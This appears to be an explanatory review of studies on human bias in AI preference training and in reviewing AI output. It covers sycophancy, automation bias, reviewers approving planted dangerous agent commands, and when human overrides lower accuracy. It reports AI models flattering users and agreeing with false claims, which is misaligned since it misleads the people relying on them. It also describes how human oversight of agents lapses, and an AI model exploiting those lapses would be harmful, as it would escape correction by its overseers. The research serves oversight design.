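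Differences between countries are harder to isolate. The annotators from five countries in Community Alignment showed almost no overall preference for agreement, unlike Chatbot Arena's users. But the Arena users voted on answers to their own questions, and the two projects collected different kinds of prompts. Shapira and colleagues suggest that people who write a prompt and then judge the answers will reward agreement more, because they are more likely to share the belief in the prompt. This is still a conjecture, but it would explain part of the difference without any role for nationality.

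Developers disagree about what to do with such differences. The usual method pools everyone's choices, which gives one reward model and one default assistant. Suppose that 70 per cent of annotators choose blunt answers over gentle ones four times in five, while the other 30 per cent choose gentle answers four times in five. Together they choose the blunt answer 62 per cent of the time:

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

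Under the standard formula, this corresponds to a reward gap of 0.49. An assistant that gave both kinds of answer equally often before training would give the blunt answer about 99 per cent of the time after training with a weak penalty of τ = 0.1. Its behaviour would barely reflect the minority's view, although the minority made up 30 per cent of the annotators.

A developer could instead preserve the differences by training a separate reward model for each group or letting users choose how the assistant behaves. Jury learning, which Hosking and colleagues mention, is another option. It predicts how individual annotators would label an item and lets the developer decide whose views count towards the verdict. After the GPT-4o withdrawal, OpenAI said that a single default could not suit 500 million weekly users and promised more personalities to choose from.

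Preserving differences between groups costs more, since five groups need about five times as many labels for the same precision in each. It can also bring sycophancy back. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a short profile of an invented user just before a message from that user. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by 0.3 to 21.4 percentage points, with an average of 7. A profile of a different user had little effect. It is reasonable for a model to respect a user's taste for blunt answers, but it should not agree with a false claim because the claim fits the user's profile.

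### What corrections achieve

If a developer can measure a bias, the simplest correction is to subtract it. In the flattery example, taking 0.5 × flattery off each rating would restore the full quality gain of 1.77 and leave flattery unchanged. Corrections for length and formatting in model rankings work in a similar way. Zilinskas and colleagues estimated the chance that model A's answer beats model B's from two parts:

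log odds that A wins = difference in model strength + Σ (effect of each feature × difference in that feature)

They then ranked the models by strength alone. Adjusting for formatting moved Mistral Large from 3rd to 24th place, and adjusting for length and language as well moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. But the researchers found no evidence from other tests that the adjusted ranking measured ability better. Length and formatting may partly reflect real quality, so the adjustment may remove some credit for quality along with the bias. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) improves the correction for length but leaves open whether a perfect preference would ignore length altogether. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both the original and adjusted rankings.

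Another approach retrains the reward model on extra examples that teach it not to reward a particular feature. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), this reduced the mismatch between reward models and human judgements by 22.8 per cent for vague answers, 17.1 per cent for jargon and 3.4 per cent for length. The mismatch grew from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent for list-like structure and from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent for sycophancy. Human preference is a poor standard for correcting a bias that people have themselves. The original reward models favoured sycophantic answers less than people did, so moving further from people's choices on that feature may have been an improvement.

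As a cheaper partial remedy, Sharma and colleagues began every conversation that the Claude 2 reward model scored with a request for truthful answers, which made the reward model's choices less sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting from the reward a penalty for agreeing with a false belief, just large enough that training does not make the model more sycophantic than before. They prove that this changes the trained model as little as possible but have not tested it in training. The penalty also requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult when a model agrees by implication or leaves out an objection.

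Clearer rubrics can direct annotators' attention to errors they would otherwise overlook. When Hosking and colleagues' annotators gave only an overall score, factual errors lowered it much less than refusals did. Those who first checked for a list of errors gave overall scores that reflected nearly every kind of error more closely. But a checklist can't help with errors that annotators fail to notice. The crowdworkers who missed most of the mistakes in assertive answers were using a checklist.

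The wording of a rubric can also introduce a bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading rubrics for 20 values that they expected to encourage sycophancy. The rubric for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views". For each value, they trained one small model with an LLM judge that applied its rubric, and another with a rubric for the opposite value. The models trained on the original values agreed inappropriately 39.9 per cent of the time, compared with 36.9 per cent for those trained on the opposites, and the gap grew throughout training. When the researchers chose 20 values at random, the effect went in both directions, so a developer would need to test each rubric for sycophancy before training on it.

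## Why reviewers miss errors in AI output

A confident tone can mislead people who review the output of deployed AI systems, just as it misleads annotators. Reviewers also find it harder to catch errors because the system has already proposed an answer and has usually been right.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of checking for oneself. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. The radiologists gave each image a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious it looks, after seeing a category presented as an AI system's suggestion. The researchers simulated the AI. They made the first ten suggestions correct, which built trust, and 12 of the other 40 wrong.

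| Radiologists' experience | Correct rating, suggestion right | Correct rating, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms correctly. Diagnostic Imaging notes that the researchers did not test radiologists without AI, so the gaps between scores with right and wrong suggestions may partly reflect help from the right ones. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, adds that no patient's care depended on the readings and that systems in clinical use make far fewer errors.

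A person and an AI system can make the same mistake independently, which is why a comparison with unaided doctors matters. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), by Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, reports on 260 consultations that 13 family doctors held with simulated patients, some with an AI assistant's suggestions on screen. When the assistant was wrong, doctors who could see its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8 per cent of the time, compared with 38.8 per cent for doctors who could not see it. The 17-point difference is a fairer measure of the AI's influence than the 55.8 per cent, though the study was too small to rule out chance.

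Reviewers also miss things that a system fails to point out. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI had missed a cancer, the median share of cancers that readers found was 39 per cent with AI and 71 per cent without it. Eye-tracking showed that they looked at those cases less when the AI had marked nothing, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The test contained unusually many AI errors, but it suggests that readers treat the absence of a mark as a reason to stop searching.

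Training may not prevent this. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, yet those who received some deliberately wrong advice from a language model reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. The trial didn't test whether untrained physicians would have done worse. The problem also isn't specific to AI. In another experiment, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert.

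### Anchoring on the first answer

A reviewer who intends to check an AI's answer may still be influenced by having seen it. Anchoring is people's tendency to stay too close to the first answer they see, partly because that answer affects which evidence they look for. A doctor who has just read that the AI rated a heartbeat "normal" may listen for signs that it is normal. The obvious remedy is to have reviewers reach their own answer before they see the AI's.

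In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this remedy with 48 participants. Each classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation, then reduced its accuracy from 90 per cent in the first ten recordings to 60, 50 and finally 0 per cent. In the last ten, they also paired each sound with an image from a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong. Half the participants saw the AI's answer first, while the other half gave their own answer before seeing the AI's and could then change it.

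Participants' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first ten recordings to 58 per cent in the last ten. The AI was wrong about all of the last ten, and there were only two possible answers, so participants must have accepted its wrong answer 42 per cent of the time.

Deciding before seeing the AI's answer showed no sign of helping. In the last ten recordings, participants who decided first were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first. That gap could be due to chance, because each group had only 24 people and scores varied widely. Participants gave up correct answers after seeing wrong ones from the AI. Tiredness is unlikely to explain the overall decline, because the answers people gave before seeing the AI's did not become significantly less accurate.

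Participants also became less confident in their own first answers, although those answers were about as accurate as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI's reported accuracy led participants to doubt themselves instead of the system. Deciding first may work better in other settings. *Usable Is Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which techniques meant to make people think for themselves reduced over-reliance on AI.

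After the experiment, only 12.5 per cent of participants mentioned the AI's declining reliability unprompted, and 37.5 per cent did so when the researchers asked about changes in the system. The early decline would have been hard to notice. Suppose a doctor is right in a share h of cases and an AI system in a share a, and that their errors are independent. With two possible answers, they disagree when exactly one of them is right:

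share of disagreements = h × (1 − a) + (1 − h) × a

A doctor who is right 80 per cent of the time would disagree with the AI on an average of 2.6 of the first ten recordings, 4.4 of the second ten, 5 of the third and 8 of the last. The doctor could easily mistake the rise from 2.6 to 4.4 for chance. Eight disagreements in ten should be hard to miss, unless the doctor has started to agree with the AI.

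Final-year medical students made up 37.5 per cent of the participants, although the researchers found that experience did not affect the results. The AI's accuracy also fell abruptly, from 90 per cent to zero within 40 recordings. A real system might get worse gradually over months, which would give doctors more cases to learn from but a much smaller change to notice.

A poor system can go unnoticed for a long time. Sánchez describes a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers who checked it on 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. A doctor who sees one patient at a time can't calculate either figure, so someone has to monitor the results across many patients.

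### Checks that cannot reveal the fault

Reviewers who check an output can also miss an error because they check the wrong thing. For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave 36 people six short programming tasks each to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and contained a defect but passed the checks in the other two. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

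Participants missed 43 of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had results. In 79 per cent of those cases, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Most of them had tried to check it:

| How far participants got | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did any check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
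| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without such a targeted check, for a total of 28. They missed the most defects when they relied on generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In one task, code that kept a running total of a customer's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the error, because the total should have been zero, but rerunning the example might not have. In five tasks, participants produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise what it meant.

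Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. This does not prove that more time would have helped, since people who find a defect also need time to fix it. Feedback may have helped more. After the researchers showed participants their results from the first three tasks, the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28 to 51 per cent. Their checks were better targeted, though no more frequent. Practice may explain some of the improvement.

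The experiment's overall catch rate of 39 per cent depends heavily on the defects the researchers chose. Participants fixed one defect only 8 per cent of the time and another 75 per cent of the time. Some also said the tasks felt unimportant, so they made less effort than they would have at work.

### Falling vigilance

People tend to become less attentive when they monitor something for a long time and little goes wrong. In the same experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had ended in a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed a task with correct code since the failure. They may have relaxed after a single success. However, the evidence for this effect is weak, because the 11 tasks came from only six people and participants caught about 40 per cent of hidden defects both before and after a visible failure.

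A much larger experiment, reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), tested attention over a longer session. In a test environment, 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can ask for permission before it runs a command. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the request came early in the session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier requests. Fading attention may not explain the whole decline, because testers who got through that many requests may have been quicker to approve from the start.

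Both experiments involved software, but the conditions that weaken attention are common in other jobs. Sánchez lists fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads as reasons doctors become less vigilant. Adding cases to a reviewer's queue may therefore make them check each one less carefully, even if they work at the same speed.

### When errors are rare

The better an AI system becomes, the less often its reviewers find anything wrong. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 outputs contain an error, and that a reviewer catches 70 per cent of errors and wrongly flags 5 per cent of good outputs:

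errors caught: 10 × 0.70 = 7

good outputs flagged: 990 × 0.05 = 49.5

total flagged: about 57

Only about one flag in eight is correct. Three errors get through, so review reduces the error rate among passed outputs from 1 per cent to about 0.3 per cent. That is useful, but it takes a lot of work. The reviewer in the earlier cost example, who checks 20 cases an hour at $2 each, would encounter one error every five hours on average. The employer would pay about $286 for each error caught, not counting the cost of investigating the flags.

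This reviewer judges about 94.8 per cent of outputs correctly, but someone who approved everything would be right 99 per cent of the time, so a simple accuracy score would rank the reviewer lower. An employer who rewards agreement with the final outcome, or counts only false alarms as mistakes, gives reviewers a reason to stop flagging outputs.

Reviewers may also raise their standard for flagging an output, without being told to, because most of their flags turn out to be wrong. Signal detection theory, a standard model of such decisions, represents the suspicion aroused by good and faulty outputs as two overlapping bell curves. The reviewer flags any output that arouses suspicion above some threshold. If the reviewer in the example raises the threshold until only 1 per cent of good outputs are flagged, the model predicts that the share of errors caught will fall from 70 to about 44 per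 cent. The reviewer then flags about 14 outputs, nearly a third of them correctly. The flags are more reliable, but more than half of the errors get through, even though the reviewer can distinguish good outputs from faulty ones as well as before.

Breast screening shows a similar pattern. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* compares radiologists' readings of a test set with unusually many cancers to doctors' original assessments during screening, where cancers are rare. The original assessments caught a markedly smaller share of cancers but also produced fewer false alarms. This would happen if doctors required stronger signs of cancer before flagging a case during screening, although the test and routine screening differed in other ways.

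Most experiments on automation bias include many more errors than reviewers normally see. Dratsch and colleagues made 30 per cent of their main set of suggestions wrong, and a third of the tasks in Dissanayake and colleagues' study contained a hidden defect. Real systems make fewer errors, but reviewers might miss a larger share of them than these experiments suggest.

Rare errors also make it hard to measure how well reviewers perform. If a reviewer catches 7 of 10 known errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be from about 40 to 90 per cent. In ordinary work, nobody knows how many errors got through. An employer can plant known errors among real outputs to get a better estimate, as long as someone removes them before they take effect.

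### Approval as a habit

Repeated approval can become automatic. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission requests. This figure alone does not prove carelessness, because if one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent. Stronger evidence comes from testing with planted dangerous commands, which 86 per cent of testers approved.

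Users reject the agent's plans more often than its individual commands, turning down 39 per cent of them. This suggests that they read plans more closely, although they may reject a plan because they want something different. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests turned off.

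Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automatic check, so it had a commercial interest in showing that the requests worked badly. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than people with something to lose. Evidence from real use is less direct. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. A language model graded the sessions, and flagged sessions are not typical.

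People without a software background did better in Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* Participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6 per cent of the actions that went too far and about 6 per cent of those the task required. They spent about eight seconds on each decision.

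Another 35 participants first chose whether to allow, forbid or be asked about each of four types of action, such as spending money or deleting something. These rules reduced the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but participants approved 67 per cent of the unauthorised actions they were asked about, compared with 40 per cent in the first group. Part of the difference could arise because participants never saw requests for actions they had forbidden. But even counting those automatic refusals, 60 per cent of the unauthorised actions went ahead. Fewer requests therefore did not lead to more careful decisions, and habit cannot be the only reason people approve too much.

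Some of these approvals may also have been deliberate. Yan counted an action as unauthorised if the original task did not call for it, but a participant might have wanted $12 travel insurance.

Requiring approval does not guarantee that people check the output. In a study by Islam and colleagues, 63 people spent about 15 minutes using a literature review tool that paused at certain stages until the user confirmed the result. Afterwards, 35 per cent reported high trust in the AI's summaries without additional human checking. The survey measured trust rather than whether participants had checked the results, so it is only indirect evidence of careless approval.

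### Loss of skill

People who rely on a system may also lose some of the skill they need to check it. Dissanayake and colleagues cite Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which pointed out that automating routine work removes the practice people need to step in when automation fails. One person they interviewed about everyday AI use said their coding skills were "getting rusty".

The best-known measurement comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. AI systems can mark possible adenomas, growths that may develop into cancer, on the doctor's screen. In a 2025 study that Sánchez reviews, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced such a system. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures before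 and 22.4 per cent of 648 procedures after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study was observational, and the two groups contained different patients. If doctors began using AI for patients who seemed more likely to have adenomas, those examined without it would have had fewer adenomas to find. Seasonal changes or other trends could also have contributed. The detection rate was still lower after the researchers adjusted for several factors, but adjustment can't account for differences that nobody recorded. Sánchez found no other direct evidence of skill loss and treats this study as an early signal.

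If AI did cause the decline, the doctors may have become used to waiting for the system's marks and searched less carefully without them, rather than lost their ability to recognise adenomas. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. A habit would be easier to reverse than a lost skill, perhaps by having doctors regularly work without AI, but the study did not test whether detection recovered.

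### Errors that reviewers caught

Reviewers catch serious errors, particularly when the possible harm is easy to recognise. Of the 34 people in Yan's study who had to approve each action, 27 stopped the assistant from announcing publicly that the user was travelling, and 22 stopped it from permanently deleting an old work timesheet. Only four refused an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which most people would consider harmless.

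Expertise can also protect against misleading suggestions. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, some of which carried false AI marks for an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3 per cent of those scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23.3 per cent with the false marks. Very experienced readers rated 63.3 per cent as unremarkable in both cases. Each group made only 30 readings per condition, so the result does not show that experts are immune to misleading suggestions, and the experts studied by Dratsch and colleagues were not immune.

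After the AI had failed completely, participants in Schlicker and colleagues' study overrode more than half of its answers. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the task required code that treated capital and small letters the same. One programmer noticed that the supplied example did not test this, tried it, and found that the code failed.

*Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer* (2026) reports the most favourable result. Ten experienced researchers and developers gave 60 responses to cases involving agents' code, and made no unsafe approvals and raised no critical false alarms. The researchers running the study were testing their own review tool, but participants made no unsafe approvals even when they saw only fragments of source code without the tool's additions. Each case came with the relevant material already selected, so reviewers did not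 have to work out where to look.

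## When human involvement lowers the quality of the result

Human review lowers quality only when reviewers change outputs that were right. If they miss an error, the result is no worse than it would have been without review. Whether review helps overall depends on how many outputs were wrong to begin with, how many of those errors reviewers correct, and how often they change outputs that were right.

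### When corrections outweigh false overrides

Suppose an AI system answers yes-or-no questions and is right with probability a. A reviewer corrects a share c of its errors and wrongly overrides a share f of its correct answers. The final answer is right if the system was right and the reviewer left it alone, or if the system was wrong and the reviewer corrected it:

accuracy after review = a × (1 − f) + (1 − a) × c

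This is higher than a, the accuracy without review, only if:

f < c × (1 − a) / a

A more accurate system gives the reviewer fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to spoil, so the limit on f falls quickly:

| AI accuracy | Errors per 1,000 answers | Limit on f if the reviewer corrects half the errors | Limit on f if the reviewer corrects every error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 12.5% | 25.0% |
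| 90% | 100 | 5.6% | 11.1% |
| 95% | 50 | 2.6% | 5.3% |
| 99% | 10 | 0.5% | 1.0% |

If an AI system is 99 per cent accurate, a reviewer who corrects half its errors fixes 5 answers in every 1,000. The review raises accuracy only if the reviewer makes fewer than 5 of the 990 correct answers wrong. The formula also holds when there are more than two possible answers, but c then includes only errors that the reviewer replaces with the right answer.

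The reviewer in the earlier example, who caught 70 per cent of rare errors and flagged 5 per cent of good outputs, would lower accuracy from 99 to about 94.8 per cent by changing every flagged answer. In the same signal detection model, the best threshold is more cautious. The reviewer would then correct about 15 per cent of errors and override 0.07 per cent of correct answers, which would raise accuracy from 99 to only 99.08 per cent.

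A second opinion would help more. An equally skilled colleague could check only the answers the first reviewer flagged, fewer than six in every hundred, and the two would change an answer only if both thought it wrong. They would correct 49 per cent of errors and override 0.25 per cent of correct answers, for an accuracy of 99.24 per cent. These figures assume that the two reviewers make their mistakes independently.

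The formula treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If leaving an error in place is 20 times as bad as making a false override, the limit on f is 20 times as high, or about 10 per cent for a reviewer who corrects half the errors of a 99 per cent accurate system. A limit that high might be justified when the errors are missed cancers and the false overrides lead to unnecessary follow-up scans, but not when the errors are mislabelled comments.

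### Seven studies of clinicians

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, bring together seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI system's answer and then made a final decision. Their counts of right and wrong answers at each step make it possible to apply the formula to real decisions:

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Errors corrected (c) | Correct answers overridden (f) | Limit on f | Final accuracy |
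|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 76.3% | 80.2% | 66% | 20.0% | 16.3% | 77.3% |
| Heart tracings | 59.3% | 70.0% | 29% | 17.3% | 12.2% | 66.4% |
| Gut bleeding risk | 73.0% | 83.5% | 49% | 16.3% | 9.6% | 77.9% |
| Small-bowel lesions | 77.7% | 80.8% | 39% | 9.9% | 9.4% | 80.3% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 82.6% | 80.0% | 63% | 10.4% | 15.7% | 84.2% |
| Colorectal lesions | 76.9% | 72.9% | 42% | 5.5% | 15.5% | 80.2% |
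| Spinal X-rays | 78.8% | 77.8% | 86% | 11.2% | 24.6% | 88.2% |

In all seven studies, clinicians were more accurate with AI than without it, but in the first four, they were less accurate than the AI system alone even with its help. The radiologists who read knee scans corrected two-thirds of the system's errors but still lowered its accuracy, because they also overrode a fifth of its correct answers. The endoscopists who examined colorectal lesions corrected a smaller share of errors but rarely overrode a correct answer, so they raised accuracy by 7 points.

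The radiologists who read the knee scans seem to have given the AI system too little weight, which is the opposite of automation bias. When a radiologist's first answer was right and the system's was wrong, the radiologist kept the right answer 202 times out of 223. When the radiologist was wrong and the system was right, the radiologist switched only 46 times out of 284. These counts fit underuse of the system better than the "dominance trap" that Campagner and colleagues describe, in which a strong AI system discourages people from correcting it. Committing to an answer first may have made the radiologists reluctant to change it. If so, having reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer can increase false overrides. This approach also did not help in the heart-sound experiment.

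Campagner and colleagues also prove that, if people never change an answer the AI agrees with, people using the AI outperform both people alone and the AI alone only if two conditions hold. People who keep their own answer when the AI disagrees must be right more than half the time, and people who switch to the AI's answer must be right to do so more than half the time. An employer could check both conditions. The second held in all seven studies, but the first held only in the three where the combination did best. Five of the seven studies used simulated AI systems, whose errors may be easier or harder to spot than those of real systems.

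### Better than people alone, worse than the best alone

The same pattern appears across a much larger set of experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper compared tasks scored on different scales using Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual scores.

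| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The first two rows apply to different decisions. A hospital that must leave the diagnosis to a doctor needs to know whether the doctor does better with AI than without it. A company that is free to automate a task needs to know whether adding a person improves on the AI's results, which it can learn only from studies that also tested the AI alone.

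One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe held the AI's accuracy at 73 per cent across tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy alone and 69 per cent with AI, which was worse than the AI alone. In classifying birds, they scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with AI, so they must have corrected at least 63 per cent of the AI's errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. This judgement matters because the person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems they reviewed.

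The results behind the average loss varied widely between experiments, and about 85 per cent of them concerned choices from a fixed set of options. For tasks where people create something, such as writing, the estimate was positive (+0.19), though the interval included zero. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the review found no overall gain or loss in studies from 2022–23. The true loss may also be a little smaller than the average, because taking the higher of two noisy averages as the baseline makes the baseline look slightly better than it is.

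The loss persists with newer AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (−0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18), though only 171 results, about 9 per cent, allowed the second comparison. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process, so some of the data may be wrong, but the agreement with the earlier review makes a large mistake in the overall pattern less likely.

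In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial of AI in diagnosis, clinicians scored 75 per cent with conventional resources, 82 per cent when they used AI for a second opinion and 85 per cent when they saw the AI's opinion first. AI clearly helped the clinicians, but a reader could easily mistake this for a sign that the clinicians improved on the AI. The AI alone scored 87 per cent, so the trial provides no evidence that they did, although the small gap could be due to chance. Cusacovich and colleagues likewise found no significant difference between AI-assisted doctors and AI alone in simulated consultations.

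### Professionals with access to stronger models

If people can use whatever a model gives them, a better model should lead to better work. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) tested this with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, who completed professional tasks either unaided or with one of 13 language models. Experts graded the results out of 7. For analysis and writing tasks that needed no outside software, the experts also graded answers the models produced alone.

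People alone averaged 3.52 on these tasks. People with AI averaged about 4.35, whichever model they used. The weaker models scored roughly 3.3 to 3.7 alone, so people improved on them. The best models scored above 6 alone, so the people who used them handed in much worse work than the model could have produced. Merali concludes that people made the strongest models' output worse.

The experiment does not establish that, because participants were doing a task with a chatbot they could use as they liked, not reviewing finished answers. Some may have asked it about only part of the task, or described the task badly, in which case the model never produced the answer that would have scored 6. On average they rated their use of the chatbot at 3.59 out of 5. A reviewer who only had to approve a complete, excellent answer might well leave it alone. The graders may also have rewarded the models' fluent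 style, as annotators often do, which would favour unedited answers.

Participants had a financial incentive to submit the best answer they could get, since they earned $15 for an acceptable task and another $15 for a grade of 5 or more. Anyone who knew that a strong model averaged above 6 could probably have doubled their pay by giving it the whole task and copying the answer. Many evidently did not do this, since the average grade stayed near 4.35. They may not have recognised how good the model was, or may have felt they should do the work themselves. Either would also be a problem in formal review, but measuring f would require an experiment in which people receive the model's full answer and choose whether to change it.

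The participants with AI still did better and faster work than those without it, so an employer comparing them only with unaided staff would have been pleased.

### Judges who overrule an algorithm

Bail decisions provide evidence from real overrides with serious consequences. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges in a US city who decided whether to release defendants before trial. An algorithm gave each defendant a risk score and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of those to detain, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

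Angelova and colleagues compared the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released with the rate they would expect if the algorithm had released the same number. The judges' rate was 2.4 percentage points higher on average, and about 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm. Most judges' overrides were no better than random. In the yes-or-no formula, overriding at random makes c equal to f, which lowers accuracy whenever the system is right more than half the time.

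Irrelevant events influenced the weaker judges, those who did not beat the algorithm. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent felony while on release, they lowered their release rate for other defendants by up to about 12 percentage points. The 10 per cent of judges who beat the algorithm did not react this way. In a survey, these stronger judges put more weight on facts the algorithm did not use, such as drug abuse, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors, including race.

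Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, so these results depend on statistical estimates. Judges may also have legitimate aims besides preventing misconduct. The two groups had similar experience, which suggests that experience alone does not make overrides reliable.

### Information the AI does not have

The successful judges illustrate one condition for a gain, which is that the person must be right in some cases where the AI is wrong. If an AI system is right 90 per cent of the time, a person is right 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 2 per cent of cases. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would then be right 98 per cent of the time. But if the person makes every mistake the AI makes, even someone who always chose the better answer would be right only 90 per cent of the time.

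*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) tests this idea on human and AI judgements of images. Combining the judgements brought an average gain of 4.2 per cent when human and AI errors were only weakly correlated. When the correlation was above a threshold derived in the paper, the gain was 0.3 per cent, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Shared information can also make people too confident. Suppose a radiologist notices a shadow on a scan that makes the odds of cancer three to one, and the AI flags the scan because of the same shadow. If the radiologist treats the AI's report as separate evidence, the odds appear to be nine to one. A test result that points four to one against cancer should then lower the probability to 43 per cent, but the radiologist who has counted the shadow twice will put it at 69 per cent and make the opposite decision.

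*A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, an MIT press release on WebWire, describes a mathematical model by Kong, Lyu and colleagues. When a person and an AI share much of their information and the person does not realise it, the team can do worse than either would alone. A more capable AI makes the problem worse, because its agreement seems to be stronger evidence. In the model, trusting the AI somewhat too little can partly compensate. Encouraging reviewers to trust an accurate system may therefore be a mistake if they do not know what its answer is based on.

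### Learning when to trust the AI

Reviewers gain little from having information different from the AI's if they cannot tell when their own judgement is better. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, argue that most experiments gave people no chance to learn this. They re-examined the 74 papers covered by the 2024 review. The typical experiment had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with such feedback.

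Berger and colleagues compared the results by whether people received feedback and whether the AI explained its answers. As before, a positive g means that the combination beat the better of the two alone:

| Conditions | Results | Hedges' g | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
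| Explanations and feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

This pattern plausibly arises because an explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive, but someone who later learns the correct answer can discover which explanations tend to accompany mistakes. Feedback without explanations made no clear difference.

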